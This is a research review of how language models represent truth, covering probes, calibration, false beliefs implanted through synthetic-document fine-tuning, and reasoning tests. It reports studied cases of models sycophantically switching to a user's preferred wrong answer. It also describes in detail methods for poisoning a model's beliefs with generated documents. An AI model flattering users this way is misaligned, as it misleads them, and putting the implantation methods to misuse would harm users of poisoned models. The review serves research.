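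The team's toy model shows more clearly how a truth direction could arise. Each training example contained two pairs of a subject and an attribute, such as France and Paris, then Japan and Tokyo. In a share *ρ* of the examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that detects from the first pair which kind of example it is reading can predict the second attribute better. With very many possible attributes, this reduces the average loss by

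H(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

bits. That is 1 bit if half the examples are true, and only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The one-layer model compares the attribute it has memorised for the first subject with the attribute it reads. When the two match, parts of the activations cancel out, leaving smaller numbers. Normalisation then rescales the activations to a standard size, which amplifies the model's prediction of the second attribute. After a false pair, less cancels out, so the model is less confident. Normalisation also lets a linear probe separate true pairs from false ones.

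In a version of the experiment with 99% true examples, a transformer memorised the attributes within about 1,000 batches. The truth direction appeared only after about 7,500 batches, around the time the model began to lower its confidence after false pairs. Small transformers trained on facts in English sentences went through the same two phases.

In these experiments, "true" means the attribute that usually appears with a subject. The false attributes are random, so they resemble the scattered errors in Krestnikov's corpora rather than the coherent ones. If most pages repeated a myth, the same mechanism would group it with the true statements.

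Ravfogel and colleagues also studied Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. In its middle and late layers, a linear classifier separated true statements from altered ones with over 95% accuracy. When the model completed a sentence about which language a person speaks, the correct answer was 4.55 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. The researchers then took the average activations for true statements, subtracted the average for false ones, and added three times the difference to the model's activations at layer 11. This tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

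### When the probe and the answer disagree

If a probe finds the truth where a model's answer is false, it is tempting to conclude that the model has the right answer and conceals it. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, checked how often the evidence supports this. They compared probes with the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The table shows the accuracy for GPT-J, with the last column giving a weighted average of the two methods' probabilities:

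| Questions | Model's answer | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

- In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the model's answer is confidently wrong. They keep the term from earlier work without claiming that the model intends anything.
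- In confabulation, the model gives a wrong answer with confidence while the probe is unsure.
- In heterogeneity, the probe and the model each do better on different questions.

On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors on it. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were barely more accurate than chance, and the researchers think a better prompt would probably change the pattern.

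Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions. Unlike the model, the probe had also learned from labelled examples. When the team trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, the model became 6.9 percentage points more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, but remained 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ.

### Fiction, role-play and invented places

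In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" therefore counts as true in much the same way as a fact about boiling water. This suggests the probe measures whether a statement agrees with an established account, whether or not the account describes the real world.

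The same probes, trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth, failed on sycophantic lies, scoring only about 0.55. To collect these lies, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. The probes also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the instruction.

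A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so the failures do not rule out a general truth direction. Post-training seems to make such a direction harder to find. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play Darwin and 14 other characters from the past. They used claims that are false today but that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". As controls, they added false claims that the character would have rejected, on the same topics. The role-play raised the probe's scores for the character's beliefs relative to the control claims.

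But the probe still mostly classified the beliefs as false. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on other subjects too. The probe result for emergent misalignment concerns historical atrocities, such as statements denying that they happened, so the rows do not compare the same claims.

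| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Defends a false claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim in a later question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer training on the character's worldview | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on sample answers, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the probe score barely changed. A false statement made in character is therefore weak evidence that the model's internal separation of true from false has changed.

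The old beliefs scored 0.43 on the probe after this training, which implies a score of about 0.38 before it, well above the average for false statements. So the probe may be responding partly to how often people have asserted a claim. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it might track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models on statements about things that do not exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Ordinary probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false. A probe with a third category, "neither", did much better, and the directions for true and false were not exact opposites. The success of the three-category probe is evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that a transformer has no internal way to detect that it lacks a fact.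 This evidence is limited, though, because recognising an unfamiliar name is easier than recognising that one does not know a familiar person's birthday.

Invented claims in a prompt can disrupt a model's answers. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, put 100 invented claims in the prompts of 21 models, then asked whether a real statement was true, false or neither. With invented claims about cities, the typical model stopped accepting about half of the true statements it had previously accepted, compared with 27% when the claims were about fictional cities such as Bikini Bottom.

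When the researchers instead retrained a probe with the invented claims labelled as true, fewer than 8% of its judgements changed. Retraining a probe leaves the model's activations unchanged, so this result does not show that the models' internal states stayed stable while their answers changed. The prompt can also affect the activations. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement changed the truth direction almost completely.

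Probes also have trouble when a model has to work out whether a statement is true. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on such statements scored 0.82 on them, while one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. In arithmetic, the activations clearly separated right from wrong answers after one operation, but much less clearly after two or three. These results would be expected if a model can recall where each city is but cannot reliably count them in a single pass. They support using written reasoning for such questions, although the team tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and did not check whether the models could answer correctly.

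Simple facts seem to be better than exam questions for training a probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, in Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple facts generally did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than probes trained on MMLU questions.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Liu and colleagues point out that a probe can detect information the model never uses. The probe combines thousands of activations in a way that the model itself may not. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

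Marks and Tegmark replaced activations and Ravfogel intervened in Llama 3 8B, and both interventions changed the output in the expected direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a control when they moved activations along a truth direction. They compared the effect on the correct ending of a sentence with the effect on a random ending of the same length. The two effects differed by 0.44 standard deviations with their own probe and by 0.16 with a probe of the kind Marks and Tegmark had used.

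Ying and colleagues got a less favourable result. They extracted one direction that worked for every kind of truth and others that each worked for only one kind, then used them to change how Llama 8B answered short factual questions. Most of the specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer against a wrong one, by about 5% on average, but the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Neither type had much effect when the model already favoured the wrong answer. The team suggests that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence what the model writes.

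The objection is therefore strong against the idea that a single truth direction controls all of a model's answers. It is weaker for simple facts, where several interventions have changed the output. Even for these facts, a large artificial change to the activations could affect the output in ways that do not occur in normal use.

### What base models' confidence shows

Output probabilities avoid this problem because they directly determine what the model writes. If they are well calibrated, they can help predict its errors.

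Researchers can read a model's confidence in a short answer directly from its probabilities, but with longer answers they have to count different wordings, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", as the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. A model has semantic calibration if this confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where that answer's share is 70%.

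In their account, prediction alone can produce this because correcting a mismatch lowers the loss, as it does for single statements. If a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% on a set of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the average loss by

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

Training should find such an improvement if it is easy to learn. The model must be able to estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer, but it does not need to know which answer is correct.

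The results agreed with this account. In more than 650 tests on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without writing out their reasoning. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, so good calibration does not require much knowledge.

This is good evidence that pretraining teaches models about their own errors. But pretraining calibrates a model to the answers in its training text, and those answers match the truth only where the text is mostly right. A model that is well calibrated on average on trivia can still make confident errors about popular myths.

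### What post-training and reasoning do to confidence

Post-training often makes models overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and one trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on human preferences was not. The loss used in preference training does not reward accurate probabilities.

A chain of thought disrupts calibration in a different way. On a hard mathematics problem, a model usually cannot predict its final answer before working it out, so it cannot adjust its probabilities in advance. Base models that were well calibrated when they answered mathematics questions directly gave better answers when they reasoned in writing, but they became underconfident. For example, if 60% of a model's chains reach the right answer to each question and the rest end in various wrong answers, the most common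 answer is always right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%.

Developers can train reasoning models to state their confidence more accurately. *CALIBER* (2026) separates a model's confidence that it can solve a problem, stated before reasoning, from its confidence that its answer is right, stated afterwards. Training each on its own target improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning, and reports better calibration on arithmetic and factual questions.

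*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models whose stated confidence still clusters around a few values after such training. Adding a preparatory training stage reduced the clustering. With one training method, this stage raised the rank correlation between average confidence and accuracy from 0.62 to 0.98 across mathematical benchmarks, but only from 0.55 to 0.64 across general reasoning benchmarks.

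How informative a model's confidence is also depends on where in the chain it is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that, in mathematical tests, the confidence of models trained by reinforcement learning became informative only after they had settled on an approach. Weighting their answers by confidence beat an ordinary majority vote by 6.1 percentage points. In on-policy distillation, a model generates output and learns from a teacher's judgements of it. The confidence of models trained this way was informative early in the chain, but later on, higher confidence could indicate a wrong answer.

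## False claims added to trained models

Researchers can test whether reasoning can remove a false belief by first putting one into a model's weights. They then know which claim is false, which text the model learned it from, and what the model answered before. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false claims. It counts a claim as deeply believed if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true claims.

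### How the claims go in

The claims fall into four groups, according to how strongly the model's earlier training contradicts them:

| Kind of claim | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | News reports, but no basic principle |
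| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Facts that expose the error on close inspection |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each claim, the researchers described a world in which it is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model turned each description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the whole collection. Further training of a finished model on a much smaller body of text is called fine-tuning.

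They compared it with two methods that take less compute. The first was to state the claim in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The second, AlphaEdit, changes selected weights to replace one association with another, for example changing the temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

### What the models do with them

A model that had learned the cake claim could repeat it when asked, so the researchers also used tasks that never mentioned the claim. They asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Fine-tuned models and models given the false claims in the prompt generally used them in such tasks, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. Results for recent events are less informative because the original model often favoured the false version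 already.

Fine-tuned models kept the false claims under pressure more often than prompted models did. When the researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, fine-tuned models gave the false answer only slightly less often, while prompted models often dropped it. The same happened when a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Fine-tuned models often argued back, citing details from the invented world.

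A linear probe trained on general knowledge classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same for claims in the prompt, which the models gave up easily, so this result cannot show that a belief is settled.

A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted together. The researchers trained probes to separate true from false on all subjects but one, then tested them on the remaining subject. The probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all the ones about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Catching a claim does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have picked up traces of that style.

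### Longer reasoning

The test that bears most directly on the dispute used Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims, two egregious, two subtle and two about events before the training data ended. They then increased the model's reasoning in four ways:

- They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thinking before the answer.
- They asked for increasingly deep and rigorous analysis from first principles.
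- They told the model to think for a stated time, from five seconds to a full working day.
- They set an exact number of reasoning tokens, cutting off longer chains and preventing shorter ones from ending.

Every version told the model to think critically about the question, the reliability of its own knowledge and possible contradictions with other facts. The amount of reasoning barely changed how often the model gave the false answer. In one chain of reasoning, the model recalled that 350°F is the common advice for cakes, compared the two temperatures and settled on 450°F.

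The model switched between the true and the false claim partway through its reasoning in 10% of chains or fewer. It usually switched from false to true on egregious claims, but from true to false on more plausible ones. More reasoning was also largely ineffective when the prompt described both the true and the false world in full and asked which was more likely. Because that prompt contained the truth, missing information cannot explain the failure.

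This is strong evidence that a model cannot always correct by reasoning what its training text got wrong. The model checked the claim against other things it remembered, but many of those also came from the documents. In another experiment, a model had learned the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to repair a trading program, it cited the invented researcher who had supposedly discovered the effect. Implanted claims like these are consistent with one another, so a model that searches them for contradictions finds few.

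The test covered only one model and six claims, and it stopped at 1,200 reasoning tokens because Qwen mostly repeated itself beyond that. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training had not rewarded models for questioning their firm beliefs. A model trained to do so might resist the false claims better. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, however, the larger ones accepted the false claims at least as readily as the smaller ones.

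Sutradhar and Roger tested whether models trained on a false fact have hidden doubts about it that longer reasoning might bring out. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in a model's middle layers into the words they make more likely, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In Qwen3-8B models fine-tuned on one false fact each, these words appeared for other false facts but not for the implanted one. The method therefore detected no hidden doubt about the implanted fact.

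### Claims that other knowledge contradicts

Blatantly false claims were harder to implant and easier to dislodge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a passage that asserted it.

The probability the original model assigned to a false claim was a good predictor of how well the claim would take hold. Slocum and colleagues measured this by giving the original model a choice between the true and false versions and recording the probability of each. On most tests, these probabilities accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well the 24 claims took hold. Most claims began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Egregious claims took hold better with more documents and more variety among them. When the researchers kept the amount of training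 the same but used only 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50%.

This gives some reason for optimism. Nobody told the model during fine-tuning that the inverse cube law was wrong, so its resistance must have come from what it had already learned. A false law of gravity conflicts with much more of that knowledge, including planetary orbits, tides and many worked problems, than a false report about a golfer, which conflicts with a few news stories.

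Experiments that directly edit a model's weights show how such connections can restore a fact. *ThinkEval* (2025) gives the example of changing Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. If the edited model still links Harry to his schoolmate Ron Weasley, Ron to Gryffindor, and Gryffindor to Hogwarts, it can get back to the original fact in three steps. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that edited models still contain the original facts and that the edits only suppress them. Switching off a small set of the model's components, chosen using a few edits, could recover facts that other edits had hidden.

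A model can also reject an edit while reasoning if the prompt contains evidence against it. *CRANE* (2026) describes a multimodal model that explicitly rejected an edited fact in its chain of thought because of what the image showed. The usual test would have missed this because it supplies the expected answer and gives the model no chance to reason.

Reasoning therefore corrects a false claim best when the surrounding facts a model has learned are still true. Synthetic documents make correction harder because they change those facts too. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of documents hardly affected whether a model repeated a claim, but greatly affected whether it used the claim when answering related questions. This counts partly against both sides, because reasoning depends on the stored facts around a claim, and those facts help a model reject a falsehood only where the training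 text has not supplied false ones that support it.

### Documents labelled as false

In the pessimistic argument, the problem is that training text lacks labels. Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of labels by placing a warning at the top of every synthetic document. The short version described the document as inserted into training data to make models believe a falsehood. A longer version also listed the false parts. Another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

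The warnings weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. Yet when the researchers showed a model one of these documents and asked whether it was trustworthy, it easily found the warning and identified the text as false. Even without warnings, the original Llama rated documents on most of the subjects as highly artificial, but it still learned their claims.

One kind of label that did work was an instruction, at the start of training conversations, to pretend that a false description was true. When the researchers later removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. The same instruction was only partly effective when placed at the top of a document instead of a conversation.

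These results weaken the optimists' point that encyclopedias and fact-checking sites already label many falsehoods. A warning that a model understands when reading a document may have little effect when the model trains on that document. But the synthetic documents followed each warning with several hundred words that asserted the falsehood, while a useful correction also gives the truth. NASA's page on the seasons, for example, gives the true cause, so a model that learns to predict the page also learns the right answer.

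### Learning how much to trust a source

Krasheninnikov and colleagues got a model to use a label by making the label informative. In their experiment with aliases, only one of the two labels marked statements that agreed with the questions and answers, and the model later relied more on new statements with that label.

They also varied how reliable the good label was. When half the statements under it were true, the label carried no information, and the model relied on whether each statement agreed with the questions. When 95% were true, the model absorbed the false 5% more than it absorbed true statements under the bad label.

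The team's main explanation concerns the training steps themselves. A gradient is a list showing how the loss would change with each weight, and training moves the weights the opposite way. A small step on a statement changes the loss on a related answer by approximately

change in loss(answer) ≈ −*η* × ∇loss(statement) · ∇loss(answer)

where *η* is the size of the step and the dot multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, learning the statement also makes the matching answer more probable. Once the model had trained on the questions and answers, the gradients were more closely aligned for new statements with the reliable label than for those with the unreliable one, before the model had trained on either. The model would then learn more from the better source without assessing it at all. Training on very large batches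 of examples weakened the effect until it almost disappeared. That fits the explanation, but such training also made the model worse at everything else.

In the standard version, a linear probe on the model's activations could not identify which label had come with an alias. If the model does not retain where it learned a claim, it cannot use a chain of thought to discount the claim for coming from a bad source. The probe succeeded when the alias came before the label, so this information is not always lost. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers another explanation, in which the model infers how reliable a source is from what best explains the other text it has seen.

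Follow-up work leaves it unclear how much this matters outside artificial data. Slocum and colleagues attributed the claims in their documents to well-known institutions, invented institutions or no particular source, and found no strong effect on belief. This may be because their corpus had no second set of documents that rewarded trust in one source over another. By contrast, *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models consistently preferred the more credible source when choosing between conflicting claims in a prompt, where they can compare sources directly.

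Training can also make a model rely too readily on the claims it is given. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents that each came after a tag stating the document's main claim, which was usually false. They then put new false claims in the tag and counted how often the model used them as its own knowledge without mentioning their source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The model had learned to expect the text after a tag to be consistent with the claim inside it.

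### Why fine-tuning differs from pretraining

All these experiments add claims in concentrated form. Slocum and colleagues' documents about one claim contained about 20 million tokens. They made up half of the documents in the fine-tuning collection, and no later training followed that might have corrected the claim. Spread through Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text, they would make up about three tokens in every million.

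Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, describe three consequences of training a model on narrow data. Most of the model's behaviour doesn't affect the loss during this training, so it can change in ways nobody intended. The model also overuses ideas from the new text, even on other subjects. Finally, they suspect that what the model learns this way is more fragile than what it learns from varied text.

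The second effect was easy to see in the false-fact experiments. Without the ordinary web pages, a model trained on claims about an ALS drug might bring up the drug when asked how to choose a career in health policy. When the researchers said they had recently taught a model something false and asked what it was, the model sometimes named the implanted subject. It did so about as often when they said they had taught it something true, so it was detecting an unusually prominent subject rather than a false claim. Adding web pages and starting every synthetic document with a fixed tag reduced the effect.

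*Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a model's activations also indicate roughly when in training it learned about something, and that the model can use this information. A model could therefore in principle trust its newest beliefs less, but this would not help with an error it had learned throughout pretraining.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) measured how far the damage spreads in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They trained models on synthetic documents that described an AI system's behaviour and mentioned invented companies and people, then asked the models whether unrelated things were real or fictional. The table shows Qwen3-14B's average results across four sets of documents. "Transferred" means they trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting weight change to the post-trained model.

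| Model | Belief that things in the documents are real | Gap between real things and unrelated made-up ones | Gap between real things and well-known fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 87 points | 85 points |
| Trained after post-training | 95% | 31 points | 39 points |
| Transferred from the base model | 98% | 70 points | 63 points |

Training the finished model made it generally worse at telling what exists from what doesn't. The model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Starting every document with a tag, as Slocum and colleagues did, removed much of this effect.

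Nutter and colleagues also ran the stages in the natural order for one set of documents, training a base model on a mixture of the documents and ordinary web text and then post-training it on 200,000 examples. This model believed in what the documents described as firmly as the other models did, at 94% to 95%. Its belief in unrelated made-up things was only 5 points higher than that of a comparable model not trained on the documents, whereas training on the documents after post-training raised it by roughly 30 points. The spread of belief to unrelated things therefore came mostly from the late, concentrated training, but belief in what the documents described did not depend on that training. The mixture still had a far higher proportion of synthetic documents than a real pretraining corpus, and no other text contradicted what they made up.

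The same comparison raises a doubt about experiments on reasoning. The model trained after post-training scored 3% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 82% before. A model this damaged might fail to question a false belief because it can hardly reason about anything. This probably does not explain the results with Qwen3-32B, which compared the two baking temperatures coherently in its reasoning. Sutradhar and Roger's fine-tuned models also did about as well as the original on three standard tests, including GSM8K. But researchers studying implanted beliefs need to report such scores before they can blame reasoning itself.

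Cloud and Slocum point out that commercial models also go through fairly narrow training after pretraining, and that customers can fine-tune some of them on data of their choice. The experiments closely resemble those cases. For errors from pretraining, the experiments show that a falsehood in the weights can survive reasoning, but not how many popular errors take hold that firmly when the corpus also contains true accounts of the same subject.

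## Tests on mathematics and logic

In mathematics and logic, the answer follows from the question and a set of rules. A model that applies the rules correctly can reach an answer that nobody has written down, or that most writers on the subject thought was false. If written reasoning can lead a model to truths that its training text didn't supply, the evidence should be clearest in these subjects.

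### Direct answers and chains of thought compared

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared direct answers with chains of thought, giving 1,218 comparisons. On average, a chain of thought added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across those three areas, the average score rose from 45.5 to 56.9. On all other tasks, it rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

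The team then tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found the same pattern. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and up to 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder problems. The gain was close to zero on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. On the broad exam MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or in the model's output.

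Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits naturally into a formal system that people agree on, as "12 × 4" does. A question about where on a river you could fill an upright cup on a sunny day takes some thought but is not symbolic.

Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Models that had turned a problem into a formal plan carried it out better when they wrote out the steps than when they answered at once, but passing the plan to an ordinary solver program worked better still. This fits the theory that a chain of thought mainly adds serial computation, which conventional software does without mistakes. The comparison with direct answers also somewhat favours chains of thought, because a model that writes more computes more. Sprague and colleagues say a fair test would give both methods the same amount of computation.

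These results are dated because they come from models that reasoned when a prompt told them to, while today's reasoning models do so by default. Models also reason at much greater length now. Slocum and colleagues stopped their test of implanted beliefs at 1,200 reasoning tokens, while the Anthropic model that solved a famous problem in October 2026 produced 14 million tokens of output. In 2024, Sprague and colleagues said that wherever chains of thought helped, people already had more powerful tools, but in 2026 models proved results that no solver program had managed.

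### When the right answer looks unlikely

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of three turns CAT into FDW. Because the hidden message can be any string of letters, researchers can change how probable the answer is while keeping the rule the same.

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 on decoding seven-letter strings written in shift ciphers, using all 25 possible shifts. The strings ranged from words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Without written steps, GPT-4 decoded no strings correctly at most shifts. It averaged 32% accuracy when it wrote out the decoding one letter at a time. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the reasoning.

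GPT-4's accuracy at decoding shift ciphers generally fell as the shift grew, as one would expect if each extra step added a chance of error. It recovered for the largest shifts, since moving a letter back 25 places is the same as moving it forward one. But accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which takes the most steps. Internet forums use that shift to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, and it is by far the most common one in ordinary text.

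GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the hidden string was, ranging from 26% to 70%. If mistakes in the seven letters were independent, it would have gotten about 82% of individual letters right in the worst case and 95% in the best, even though the same rule applied to every letter.

Preferring familiar words makes sense for real messages, which seldom contain nonsense, and it probably corrects some slips. It becomes a problem when the right answer is improbable, as surprising truths usually are. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models reasoned, but noisily, and that memory and probability influenced the result. The models had to remember the alphabet from training, but they needed it for both probable and improbable strings, so gaps in that knowledge are unlikely to explain the difference between the two.

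### Deduction from false premises

A logic puzzle can also require a model to set aside what it has learned. PrOntoQA is a program that generates true-or-false questions about a list of given statements. In its hardest version, the statements are false in the real world and are mixed with irrelevant ones. If a puzzle stated, for example, that all cats are reptiles and that Rex is a cat, the correct answer to whether Rex is a reptile would be "true".

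In *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) gave puzzles of this kind to three leading models in December 2023 and three in August 2024. Each puzzle took one, two or three steps of deduction, and guessing would score about 50%. They also taught the models strategies from theorem-proving software. In the bottom-up strategy, a model starts from the given facts and applies the rules until it reaches the statement in question.

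| Model and date of test | Accuracy with no strategy | Average tokens written with no strategy | Accuracy when told to reason step by step | Accuracy with bottom-up strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | 47% | 20 | 65% | 69% |
| Gemini Pro, 2023 | 48% | 3 | 62% | 72% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 83% | 2 | 75% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus, 2024 | 83% | 316 | 84% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 93% | 300 | 93% | 95% |
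| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 73% | 88 | 86% | 98% |

GPT-4 was right 83% of the time with answers of about two tokens, so it could often follow false premises without any written reasoning. A general instruction to reason step by step didn't help, but a specific strategy did. With the general instruction, accuracy dropped to 75%, which is within the variation between trials.

The 2024 models often wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt didn't ask for it. McGinness and Baumgartner attributed almost all the progress since GPT-4 to this behavior and concluded that progress in reasoning had stalled. The 2026 proofs have made that conclusion outdated. The behavior still affects how to interpret older comparisons, because a newer model's seemingly direct answer may include a chain of thought.

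The researchers counted an unclear answer as "false", which may have given some undeserved credit to models that gave unclear answers. They also checked the reasoning and found that responses with correct reasoning were more likely to reach the correct conclusion. But these puzzles test only whether the reasoning is valid, so a model can reason well and still reach an untrue conclusion, such as that Rex is a reptile.

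### A truth that the literature spoke against

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every assignment takes up to 2^*n* attempts. In August 2026, the best known method took about 1.307^*n* steps, or roughly 2^(0.386*n*), according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026).

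In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a limit on how fast methods for solving the 3-SAT problem can become. Under their exponential time hypothesis (ETH), there is a constant *c* greater than zero such that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables.

Computer scientists relied heavily on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), though they knew it was unproved. The lecture notes *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* (Beame, 2024) observe that after more than 50 years, the best methods for the problems it covers barely improved on brute force. Beame considered it reasonable to conjecture that this reflected the problems' true difficulty. Other researchers used ETH to argue that many further problems were hard. A model that had learned only what experts usually wrote would have said that a much faster method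 probably doesn't exist.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier, with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^o(*n*) steps, where o(*n*) is an exponent that becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows, so for any positive constant *c*, the algorithm needs fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps once *n* is large enough.

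The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a much smaller factor, the number of steps is at most

2^(*C* × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))

for some constant *C*. The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when *n* is 2^16, one half when *n* is 2^256, and still one sixteenth when *n* is 2^65,536.

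In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version of the algorithm that achieves this bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. Anyone who timed the algorithm on real inputs would have seen exponential growth and taken it as support for ETH, so the refutation had to come from a proof.

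This result is hard to reconcile with the view that a model just gives the most frequent answer in its training text. Experts mostly expected the opposite conclusion, and no document contained the algorithm for a model to copy. It also contradicts Brette's claim that a statistical model of an inconsistent internet could never reason consistently, at least in mathematics, where a long proof fails if a single necessary step is wrong. We can't infer from it what a model can learn from prediction alone, because developers also train such models with rewards for correct answers.

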